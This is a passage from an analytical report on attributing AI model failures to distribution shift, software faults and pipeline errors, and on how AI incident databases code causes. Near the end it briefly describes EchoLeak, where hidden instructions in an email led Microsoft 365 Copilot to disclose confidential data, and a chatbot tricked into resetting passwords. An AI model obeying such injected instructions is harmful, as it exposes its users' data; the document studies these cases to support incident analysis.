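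The evidence in Benavides does not include real figures for this comparison. The two sides disagreed about whether drivers with such systems are distracted more often. Cummings had no empirical data showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people, although Tesla's surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought it meant the car could drive itself. Tesla had published a report purporting to show that its cars were far safer with Autopilot on. Such a comparison would need to account for road type, because a feature used mainly on highways will look safer if highways have fewer crashes per mile.

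The Chamber's reasoning is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot than for a car, because no provider could list in advance everything that people will type into it. But a provider that runs the chatbot on its own computers can watch how people use it, and can foresee more as its records grow. The same is true of a carmaker that collects data from its cars. Alan Moore, another of the plaintiffs' experts in Benavides, proposed that Tesla should have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. McGee had 23 forced disengagements in three months, so he would have reached that limit, though nobody can say whether he would have been locked out on the day of the crash.

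## Measuring how much of a failure a shift explains

The Florida jury put Tesla's share of the fault at 33%. Statisticians also divide failures into shares, but theirs are shares of a drop in performance, and each share belongs to a change in the data. The drop they divide is

E_Q[ℓ(f(x),y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(x),y)]

f is the model, P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the distribution in use. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. E_P and E_Q are its averages over P and Q. Because f and ℓ are the same on both sides, the formula attributes the whole difference to the data, which is valid only if nobody changed the model, the software that runs it or the test.

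### Faults in the software

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude, a family of models made by the company Anthropic, was giving worse answers. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models, which InfoQ (2025) summarises:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of the requests to one model, Sonnet 4.
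- A badly configured set of servers corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, disrupted the step that finds the likeliest next words. It affected a fourth model for almost two weeks.

The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. One bug began on August 5 and grew worse from August 29, according to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted missing the problems for too long. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim outsiders could not easily check.

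None of the three bugs is a distribution shift, because users could have sent exactly the same requests as in July and still received worse answers. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of requests wrong, but gets 50% wrong when they go to the wrong server. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall error rate is 12.2%, which looks like a moderate decline everywhere. An investigator who splits the errors by server will find 5% on some and 50% on others. Investigators can also replay old requests, but they need many runs to compare error rates rather than single answers, because tiny rounding differences between chips can change a model's answer to the same question even without a bug.

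The fault can also lie in the product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, explains a later decline in its coding tool, Claude Code. In March the company lowered the default for how long the model thinks, to make the tool faster. Three weeks later it released an update with a bug that made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning after a session was idle for an hour. In April it added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words or fewer, which one evaluation later showed caused a 3% drop. The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Developers who used the same models directly were unaffected, so testing the models alone would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

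### A changed model or a changed test

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so "prime" was always the right answer. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". Neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. In one transcript, GPT-4 listed every divisor it would need to try, then answered without trying any of them.

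The size and direction of the change therefore depended on how many primes the test contained. Suppose each version gave its favourite answer 97.6% of the time, whatever the number:

| Numbers in the test | Share that are prime | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 | 11% | 13% | 87% |

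A researcher who had drawn numbers at random from that range would have announced a spectacular improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor found a similar problem with the programming test, which checked whether GPT-4's answer would run unedited. The June version added text around its code, so its answers failed even when the code was good. When Chen and colleagues later revised their paper, they removed the extra text, and GPT-4's score rose from 50% in March to 70% in June. Their reply to the criticism was reasonable, though, because they had asked for only code and the June version no longer followed that instruction.

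Much of the argument was about the difference between capability, which is what a model can do, and behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular request. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the results showed changed behaviour and gave no evidence of lost capability. That seems right, but a company whose program relied on getting bare code would still have had a real failure. Its cause was a new version of the model, since neither the company's requests nor the correct answers had changed. OpenAI offered dated versions of its models, so the company could have tested this by sending the same requests to both the old and new versions, but only during the few months that OpenAI kept the old one available.

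### Dividing a rise in errors

Once investigators have ruled out these other causes, they can measure how much each shift contributed to the drop in performance. In a hypothetical case, a courier company uses a model to predict which parcels will arrive late. Then a bridge closes, and parcels to some city addresses start arriving late. The company also starts delivering more parcels to the countryside.

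| Addresses | Share in training | Share in use | Error in training | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 90% | 60% | 5% | 10% |
| Countryside | 10% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The total error rate in training is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5%. In use it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18%, a rise of 10.5 points. If the mix of addresses within the city and within the countryside has stayed the same, the rise comes from the changed mix of the two groups (subpopulation shift) and the changed relation between a city address and a late parcel (concept drift).

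If an analyst changes the mix first, the new shares and old errors give a total of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15%, so the mix accounts for 7.5 points and the changed relation for the remaining 3. If the analyst changes the relation first, the total is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12%, so the relation accounts for 4.5 points and the mix for 6. The answers differ because the bridge raises the error only for city parcels, which make up a smaller share of the total after the mix has changed.

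Many analysts average over all the orders, because there is no statistical reason to prefer one. This average is called the Shapley value, after a method from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players. Here it assigns 6.75 points to the mix and 3.75 to the relation.

Fixing only one cause would reduce the total by less than that cause's share. If the company corrected only the errors that the bridge caused, the total would fall from 18% to 15%, which is 3 points rather than 3.75. If it instead gave up its new countryside business and left the model alone, the total would fall to 12%, which is 6 points rather than 6.75. Doing both would remove another 1.5 points on top of these two reductions.

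### DISDE

The courier's table has two rows, but a model that uses forty facts about each person would need a table with millions of rows, most of them empty. Some people in the new data may also have no counterpart in the old data, so nobody can compare the old relation with the new one for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid both problems with a four-step method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition).

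1. Analysts pool the inputs from training and from use, and train a second model, the domain classifier, to guess where each input came from.
2. They use the classifier's guesses as weights. A training case counts for more if it looks like a case from use, and a case from use counts for more if it looks like a training case. Both sets then approximate a "shared distribution", made up of inputs that are common in both places.
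3. They measure the original model's error on the training distribution, on the reweighted training cases, on the reweighted cases from use and on the cases from use as they are. (For the training distribution they need cases that the model did not learn from, or they would mistake overfitting for shift.)
4. They subtract each figure from the next, which gives three terms that add up to the whole drop.

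If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in training and in use, the shared distribution is proportional to

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the courier, the shared mix is 82% city parcels and 18% countryside parcels. The four error rates are 7.5%, 9.5%, 13.6% and 18%. The first term, 2.0 points, comes from moving from the training mix to the shared mix, in which difficult countryside parcels are more common. The second, 4.1 points, comes from the changed relation, measured on the shared mix. The third, 4.4 points, comes from moving from the shared mix to the mix in use, and it captures inputs that were rare or missing in training. DISDE therefore assigns 6.4 points to the mix and 4.1 to the relation. This is a fourth answer for the same parcels, and all four are arithmetically correct. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions changed little under other reasonable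 definitions of the shared distribution, but an analyst who reports a share should name the method behind it.

The main example is a model that used 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE assigned 0.78 percentage points of the drop to the first term, 6.29 to the changed relation and 1.35 to the third term, so the changed relation accounted for about three-quarters of the drop. The standard error of the 6.29 estimate was about one point.

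Cai and colleagues had produced the gap themselves by withholding each person's level of education, so it need not mean that the two states' labour markets work differently. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers put education back and retrained the model on data from West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues described the same effect for patients whose group nobody recorded. A large second term may therefore only mean that a column is missing from the data.

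Cai and colleagues also tested DISDE on biased samples. They trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The third term was 17.21 points and the others were close to zero, as expected when the training data contains no older people. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, the first term rose from 0.23 to 2.03 points and the third fell to 5.15.

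In another experiment, on satellite images, the attribution depended on how the model represented its inputs. An ordinary classifier lost about 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, and DISDE attributed all of the loss to a changed mix of the features the classifier had learned. A second classifier, trained to use only features that look alike in old and new images, lost about 7.0 points, but DISDE attributed 5.29 of them to a changed relation between the features and the correct answers. The photographs and correct answers were the same in both cases, so forcing the features to look alike had mostly moved the loss from the changed mix to the changed relation.

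DISDE can divide only a loss that is an average over cases. At the clinics with the pneumonia software, precision fell but overall accuracy did not, so DISDE would have nothing to divide. An analyst could look only at flagged patients, among whom the share of wrong flags rose from 31% to 68%, but DISDE would then assign much of the rise to a changed relation between input and outcome. The analyst could also run DISDE with the outcome in place of the input, which would assign the whole rise to the lower frequency of pneumonia. The analyst has to decide which form suits the incident.

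### Shapley values and the causal graph

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) ask the analyst to make that decision openly. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The graph splits the joint distribution into mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For a hospital, the mechanisms might be the distributions of patients' ages, of their vital signs given their ages, and of their deaths given both.

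Each mechanism is a player in the Shapley calculation. For every possible set of mechanisms, the analyst estimates how much the loss would change if only those mechanisms took their new form. A mechanism's share is the average of

V(S with d) − V(S)

over all the orders in which the mechanisms could change, where V is the change in loss, d is the mechanism and S is the set that changed before it. With two mechanisms there are four sets to evaluate, as in the courier's case. With ten there are 1,024, and for large graphs Zhang and colleagues use approximations. The shares always add up to the whole change, a mechanism that stayed the same gets zero, and a mechanism whose change helped the model gets a share with the opposite sign.

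The attribution depends on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts y as a fixed multiple of x. Suppose the multiple is one half. In one version, y causes x, and x is y plus random noise. In the other, x causes y, and y is x plus random noise. If the average value of the cause rises from 0 to 2 and nothing else changes, the average squared error rises by exactly 1 in both versions, since (1 − 0.5)² × (2² − 0²) = 1. The whole increase should be attributed to P(y) in the first version and to P(x) in the second.

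Suppose that y causes x, but an analyst draws the arrow from x to y. The method will then compare P(x) and P(y|x) before and after the shift. The average y for a given x is now higher by 1, which accounts for all of the extra error. The analyst will therefore report only concept drift, although the only change was that high values of y became more common. Zhang and colleagues note that the direction of the arrows cannot in general be determined from data alone, so the analyst has to learn it some other way. One way is to ask Castro and colleagues' question about editing the image.

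Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from four hospitals in the US Midwest, after removing some of the older ones, and applied it to 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to the change in age distribution. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then cut the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The two percentages measure different things, because the model changed with the new data, but the experiment suggests that the method had found a problem worth fixing. On microscope images of tumours from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the lost accuracy to changes in the images and little to changes in the relation between image and diagnosis. That result assumes that the image causes the label, which is reasonable because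 pathologists label the slides by looking at them.

### When the model changes too

Companies often respond to a shift by retraining, so the model changes along with the data. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) study the risk of doing this in *TRACE*. In their example, a hospital is due to update its imaging model with data from a second hospital's new scanners, and it wants to know whether the updated model will do worse on the first hospital's own patients.

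TRACE compares two models rather than diagnosing a failure of one deployed model, as DISDE does. It gives an upper limit on how much the average loss on the original population could change, and this limit has four parts. Two measure how far each model's error on its training data differs from its error on new data of the same kind. The third measures how much the two models' outputs differ, and the fourth is how far the inputs have moved multiplied by how sensitive the models are to that movement.

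The terms of an upper bound add up to the most the loss could have changed, but they are not shares of the actual change. If the terms are 1, 1, 4 and 6 points, the loss has changed by at most 12 points, but it may have changed by only 2, in either direction. A large fourth term is a reason to look at the inputs, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they caused half of the damage.

TRACE does better at ranking updates by risk. Anjidani and colleagues took a model trained on photographs and made 20 candidate replacements by training it further on sketches. A score based on the last two parts perfectly separated the updates that did serious harm on photographs from the rest. Its AUROC, the chance that a harmful update scores higher than a harmless one, was 1.000, while a simple baseline that used only the models' confidence reached 0.980. If half of the updates were harmful, the baseline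 would have misordered two of 100 pairs. TRACE also assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed, so it offers no guarantee under concept drift.

### Who was affected, and which column

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop for one group. If a hospital's model goes from 85% accuracy to 83%, it may have become 2 points worse for everyone, or 20 points worse for a tenth of the patients and unchanged for the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called SHIFT to look for such groups.

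The analyst first chooses the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance that would matter. SHIFT then tests whether performance fell by more than that amount in any group of at least that size, either because the group's inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. If it finds such a group, it tests whether a change in one or a few variables would be enough to explain the drop. The method does not require a full causal graph.

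In one study, researchers trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict whether people had public health insurance, then applied it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average and by 19.4% in a group that made up half of the people there. SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected group and only with those variables worked better than retraining it for everyone (an AUROC of 0.748 against 0.730).

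Their other study moved a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital from an academic hospital to one that serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a group of about two-fifths of the patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as both a changed input and a changed relation. Singh and colleagues suspected from this combination that the hospitals defined the variable differently, and they found that staff had extracted it from the records in different ways. After they corrected this, the drop from changed inputs was no longer statistically significant. Because the patients at the two hospitals do differ, the extraction error could easily have been mistaken for a real difference between them.

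In the second stage, SHIFT flags a variable when the test fails to reject it as an explanation. A small sample makes rejection harder, so the method may flag several variables that had nothing to do with the problem. Both studies had more than 3,000 cases from each place. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each side, SHIFT detected a changed relation in one group only 56% of the time, although two rival methods did worse.

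### Faults in the data pipeline

Software often assembles a model's inputs from several databases, and a fault in that step can look just like a change in customers. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If many subscribers suddenly show no listening activity, they may have stopped listening, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software may have failed to match subscribers to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, but in the second case the subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

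To estimate how much harm each change does, Leest and colleagues start with older data whose outcomes are known. They take the pipeline faults that the company's systems have recorded and reproduce them in the old data. For example, if the current data lack the ages of 60% of subscribers, they blank out ages at that rate and fill the gaps as the pipeline would. They then reweight the old subscribers so that the columns the fault didn't affect match the current population. The model's error on this altered data is an estimate of its error today. Repeating the test with one fault repaired shows roughly how much that repair would reduce the error.

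Confusing the two sources can produce large errors in estimates of a model's performance. When Leest and colleagues simulated a real fall in listening, a standard method that assumes the population has changed estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When they simulated the matching fault instead, the same method was off by 0.16, which was worse than assuming nothing had happened. A method that assumes faulty recording was off by 0.05 for the matching fault and by 0.41 for the fall in listening.

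The combined approach usually estimated accuracy better than either alternative. With missing data in twelve benchmark datasets, its estimates were off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the method that assumes a changed population and 3.4 for assuming no change. However, the researchers planted the faults themselves, and in the main experiments they assumed that the company knew about all of them. The estimates got worse when four faults occurred at once and some went unnoticed.

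They also followed the music service over twelve weeks with five planted faults. In week 6, the failure to match user profiles affected a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. A less conspicuous fault in the payment data did the most harm, so a company that ranked the alarms by size would have started with the wrong one. In week 8, the model got much worse and the method missed the decline. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled since the week before. The decline occurred even without the planted faults, and Leest and colleagues did not establish its cause.

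### What a decomposition leaves open

The methods differ most in the data that they need.

| Method | Outcomes from deployment | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DISDE | Enough to measure the error | Some inputs that occur in both places |
| Shapley shares | Needed | A causal graph, and no new kinds of case in deployment |
| SHIFT | Needed, preferably for thousands of cases | A minimum group size and a minimum drop |
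| TRACE | Only to train the new model | Both models, and an unchanged P(y\|x) |
| Counterfactual model testing | Not needed | Older cases with outcomes, records of pipeline faults, and an unchanged relation for the columns used in weighting |

TRACE's score and counterfactual model testing do not need fresh outcomes because they assume that the relevant relation has not changed. The assumption may be sensible, but inputs alone cannot confirm it. Suppose the courier company has no delivery times yet for its latest parcels. It knows that 40% of them are going to the countryside. Assuming the relation is unchanged, it estimates an error rate of 15%, but the true rate is 18%. If the bridge had pushed the error rate for city parcels to 50%, the true rate would be 42%, and the company's records of addresses and predictions would be the same.

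Investigators therefore generally cannot rule out concept drift without outcomes from deployment, unless the input itself determines the outcome, as a clear photograph of a cat does. Lipton and colleagues' estimate of prevalence does not remove the need for outcomes, because it assumes label shift from the start.

A few hundred outcomes can be enough to detect a change in the error rate. If the company waits for the delivery times of 400 randomly chosen city parcels and the model is wrong about 40 of them, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is enough to reject the old rate of 5%. The sample has to be random, unlike the loans a lender chooses to approve.

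A decomposition does not show who or what caused the change. The courier's would attribute 6.75 of the 10.5 points to the mix of parcels whether the larger share of countryside parcels was due to a new contract with a chain of farm shops, training data that left out most rural depots, or a competitor's fake orders.

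## How incident databases record causes

An analyst needs addresses, predictions and delivery times to split the courier company's errors by cause. People who compile public records of AI failures seldom have such data. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies mainly on press reports, legal allegations and other public statements. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), its editors explain that some of the facts they lack are in company files, while others are lost because nobody kept the logs or someone destroyed them. A legal duty to report would bring out the facts in company files but not the lost ones. The editors also point out that blaming an AI system means claiming that the harm would not have happened without its behaviour, and nobody can directly observe what would have happened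 otherwise.

### From a press report to a cause

The database's main tool for recording technical causes is the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes how it is designed to work from a system's purpose, which reporters usually know, towards the cause of its failure, which they usually don't. The paper demonstrates the taxonomy on a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English.

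1. The annotator reads the reports and records the system's goal, translation.
2. The annotator looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. One is Google Translate's habit of pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. Specialists contribute what they know about how engineers build translation models and where such models tend to fail.
4. The annotator records the likely methods. Here an article mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks.
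5. The annotator widens the search to incidents that involved the same methods.
6. The annotator records the likely technical failures, in this case distributional bias and limited training data.

The evidence for the last step was a press comment that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by machine, together with specialists' general knowledge of languages with little training data. None of it came from Facebook's files. The diagnosis is plausible, but Facebook had just changed its translation system, and the new software could have had a fault unrelated to its data. Engineers could have tested this by running the old system on the same post.

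In steps 2 and 5, Pittaras and McGregor want annotators to learn from earlier labels, which is sensible when a report has few technical details. But if annotators label the first few translation failures as distributional bias, later annotators will see that label and may be more likely to choose it. Ten such labels are then weaker evidence of a pattern than ten independent diagnoses.

Annotators attach a passage from the reports to each label and can add a comment explaining their choice. They mark the label "known" if the failure almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did. In a pilot on 41 incidents, about 49% of all labels were known and 51% potential, and annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical failures to each incident.

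### Overlapping labels

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most common technical failures at each level of confidence. These were the counts in mid-2026:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
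| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

A generalization failure occurs when a model does badly on cases that were not in its training data. It is a symptom, and a limited dataset and distributional bias are possible causes. All three labels would fit a skin-cancer app whose provider trained it on no data from people over 80. Generalization failure would also fit a model that did badly on a new virus variant, even though its provider had done nothing wrong with the data. The 68 incidents are therefore not a count of either distribution shifts or biased samples.

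The confidence labels fit this reading. Annotators marked generalization failure as known almost three times as often as potential. Limited dataset leads the list of potential failures but is missing from the list of the five most common known ones. An outsider can see that a car missed a stop sign, but not how many stop signs were in its training data. Concept drift, which Pittaras and McGregor give as an example of a failure cause, is in neither list. It may be rare, or almost impossible to recognise from news reports.

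*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives an example of what a label can miss. When Luda, a Korean chatbot, made offensive remarks about minorities, annotators recorded the cause as distributional bias. With more information, they might have found out whether the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training had followed instructions that skewed their ratings. If so, the remedy would be new instructions, and collecting more conversations would not help.

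The GMF labels also suit some causes better than others. Paeth and colleagues note that a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) can do harm without any technical failure, so annotators have none to record. They reported that 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents had GMF labels in 2024. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), annotators have not applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of its incidents. A label can therefore become more common because of the order in which annotators work through the incidents.

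### Entity, intent and timing

Researchers behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published AI risks, took a simpler approach. Their causal taxonomy has three questions. Was the main cause a human, an AI system or something else? Was the outcome intentional? Did the risk arise before or after deployment? The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives answers for 988 incidents:

| Question | Answers |
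|---|---|
| Entity | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

"Intentional" here means that the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal, so the number of intentional incidents is not a count of attacks. A company that knowingly built a biased system would qualify even without hostility, and the main cause can be an AI rather than a human. Only 289 incidents have "human" or "other" as the entity, so at least 127 of the 416 intentional ones must have "AI".

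The timing question should help to separate biased training data from a changed world, but coders placed 97% of incidents after deployment. They placed 22 before deployment and marked 8 as unclear, so at least 85 of the 115 incidents of unfair discrimination and misrepresentation must be recorded as arising after deployment. Some of these may well have begun with the training data, but coders seem to have recorded when the harm appeared.

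Some risks can arise at more than one stage of the life cycle. The definition of "other" gives the example "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift". An attacker can poison the training data or alter an input years later. Training data can fail to match the conditions of use because the sample was bad or because conditions changed after deployment. An investigator who knows the facts of an incident can usually tell when its cause arose, but the name of the risk is not enough.

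### Rules for close calls

The most detailed public rules for these decisions date from November 2026. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three databases to find out whether companies had warned US investors about the kinds of harm involved. They needed one risk type for each incident, so that they could match it to the companies' filings. Their codebook has six rules for close calls, which coders apply in order:

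1. If a person deliberately used AI to do harm, the incident belongs under malicious actors. If the system failed on its own, it belongs under misinformation or system failure.
2. Harm aimed at specific victims is fraud or targeted manipulation. Harm aimed at a population is disinformation or surveillance.
3. Exposed personal data is a privacy failure, but an attack on the AI system itself is a security failure, even if data leaked as a result.
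4. Wrong information that misled someone is misinformation. A wrong action, such as a robot's, is a lack of capability or robustness.
5. A biased decision or representation is discrimination. Measurably worse accuracy for a group is unequal performance.
6. A political fake is disinformation if a campaign or political group produced or spread it, and misinformation if it is a single fake with no known author.

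The order of the rules matters when an incident has several causes. Suppose a thief gets into bank accounts by fooling a face-recognition system that makes more mistakes on older customers. Rule 1 classifies the case under malicious actors, so the unequal accuracy never appears in the tally.

Rule 1 also leaves room for judgement. In April 2026 hackers tricked Meta's support chatbot into resetting the passwords of Instagram accounts. The hackers had deliberately used an AI system to do harm, but Allmendinger and colleagues recorded the cause as a security vulnerability, presumably because they saw the chatbot as the target of the attack rather than the weapon. That is reasonable, but another coder could apply the same rule and record a different cause.

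Two of their incidents show how they distinguish bias from accuracy. In one, a researcher found that emotion-recognition software scored Black basketball players as angrier than White players who smiled just as much, which they recorded as discrimination. In the other, speech-recognition systems from five companies got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers, which they recorded as unequal performance. But software that labels a smile as anger is also inaccurate, so the label depends partly on what the researchers measured. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted cost equally well for both groups, so it would count as discrimination if judged on cost, but arguably as unequal performance if judged on illness.

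Neither label identifies the cause of the difference. The speech researchers found an equally large gap when Black and White speakers said identical phrases, so they could rule out word choice and attribute the gap to the systems' acoustic models. The codebook has no field for recording that kind of finding.

### Purpose without foreseeability

A separate field covers use. Coders state the system's intended purpose, as the EU defines it, in a clause, then classify the use that led to the harm as "within purpose", "misuse" or "unclear". For misuse, they also record whether the deployer, a user or a third party was responsible. Harm from a system's errors, bias or design counts as "within purpose" if people were using the system for its evident purpose.

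"Misuse" here includes off-label use, so coders would give the same label to a nurse who relies on an adult risk score for a teenager and to a scammer who clones a voice. The two cases would usually have different risk types.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not let coders judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which they call a legal question. This restriction seems right for people who work from press reports. Some of the best evidence of what Tesla could have foreseen was its own record of George McGee's 23 strikeouts, and few news stories about a crash would include anything like it. But the restriction also means that a count of misuse cases cannot show how often providers should have expected the misuse, so the count is not evidence that they could not have prevented it.

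The purpose can also depend on what the articles quote. An article that quotes Tesla's manual would support "misuse", because McGee was not on a highway, while one that describes Autopilot only as a system for driving a car would support "within purpose".

The clinics' false flags show how far these schemes can tell causes apart. A coder who knew the true cause would probably choose the labels below.

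| True cause | MIT causal labels | Allmendinger labels |
|---|---|---|
| End of winter | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Lack of robustness, within purpose |
| Padded training files | Human, unintentional, before deployment | Lack of robustness, within purpose |
| Images altered by the contractor | Human, intentional, after deployment | Security attack or fraud, misuse by a third party |
| X-rays of job applicants | Human, unintentional, after deployment | Lack of robustness, misuse by the deployer |

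The MIT labels separate all four causes, but only for a coder who already knows the cause. A coder who had read only that the software was wrong about most of the patients it flagged would probably choose the labels in the top row whatever the cause. Under the Allmendinger codebook, even a coder who knew all the facts would code the end of winter and the padded files the same way.

### How far coders agree

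Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models from Anthropic do the coding. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is large when one label is much more common than the others. If two coders each mark 90% of incidents "within purpose" and 10% "misuse", they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.09/0.18, or only 0.5.

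On 100 incidents, Opus and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. Over three runs, the two models scored 0.88–0.90 on risk type, 0.86–0.92 on who provided the system and 0.66–0.84 on who deployed it. There is no separate figure for misuse. Allmendinger and colleagues describe four labels in their methods: risk type, the AI subject (who suffered the harm), the AI actor (who provided or deployed the system) and impact layer (where the harm arose). Misuse isn't one of them, so even the 0.92 may not cover it. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to count off-label use, because the kappa for misuse could be 0.5 even if the average is high.

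Labels can also be wrong when the models agree, because both models used the same articles as input. If a company's first explanation was wrong and no reporter had corrected it, both could assign the same wrong cause. Human annotators differ as well. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between people who coded harms but could not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences.

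### Several factors at once

Ezell and colleagues do not ask the investigator to choose one cause. Their framework is for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. It has three categories:

- System factors come from development and design, such as poisoned or unrepresentative training data, or missing checks on inputs.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information that the agent meets in use, such as a web page with hidden instructions.
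- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handles a task, such as overlooking an input or misreading a request. (The term does not imply a humanlike mind.)

They apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. The system factor was that Copilot's software did not filter out the instructions or block the disclosure. The contextual factor was the malicious email. The cognitive error is uncertain, because the model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway.

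Public information is not enough to tell which cause applies. Ezell and colleagues would ask for logs of the email and of Copilot's outputs, the model's written reasoning, and records of changes to Copilot's defences. They warn that such reasoning does not always match how a model reached its answer.

Identifying a cause also depends on someone keeping the logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, but for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Under such a rule, evidence of a detected attack will often outlast evidence of an ordinary failure.

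The categories can overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, which scores its behaviour during training, is part of the system but also expresses the task. Ezell and colleagues allow such a factor to be recorded in either category, or both, if that helps someone find a fix. This is useful to an engineer, but it makes totals hard to compare, because two investigators could both follow the framework and file the same fault differently. The framework also has no specific entry for use outside the intended purpose, so an investigator would have to describe such use through the task or the gaps in the training data.

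### Causes from engineering records

Engineers' records contain causes that an outsider would struggle to guess. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) studied 150 production incidents in systems that combine several components, such as a search tool and a language model. They included only incidents with a documented root cause. Companies' confidential reports supplied 53 of the incidents, and public post-mortems and issue trackers of open-source projects supplied the other 97. Since most of the incidents came from public sources, the contrast is more between engineering records and press reports than between secret and public records.

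Index drift was the most common single cause listed, at 10.7%. An index stores documents as lists of numbers so that software can find the documents closest to a question, and it drifts when those numbers go out of date. At one company, a scheduled job began converting documents with a new model while the software still converted questions with the old one. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system kept producing fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

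The fault was in the software, as with Anthropic's routing error. Neither the users' questions nor the correct answers had changed. But a journalist would probably have reported that the chatbot was making things up, and an annotator might have recorded a generalization failure.

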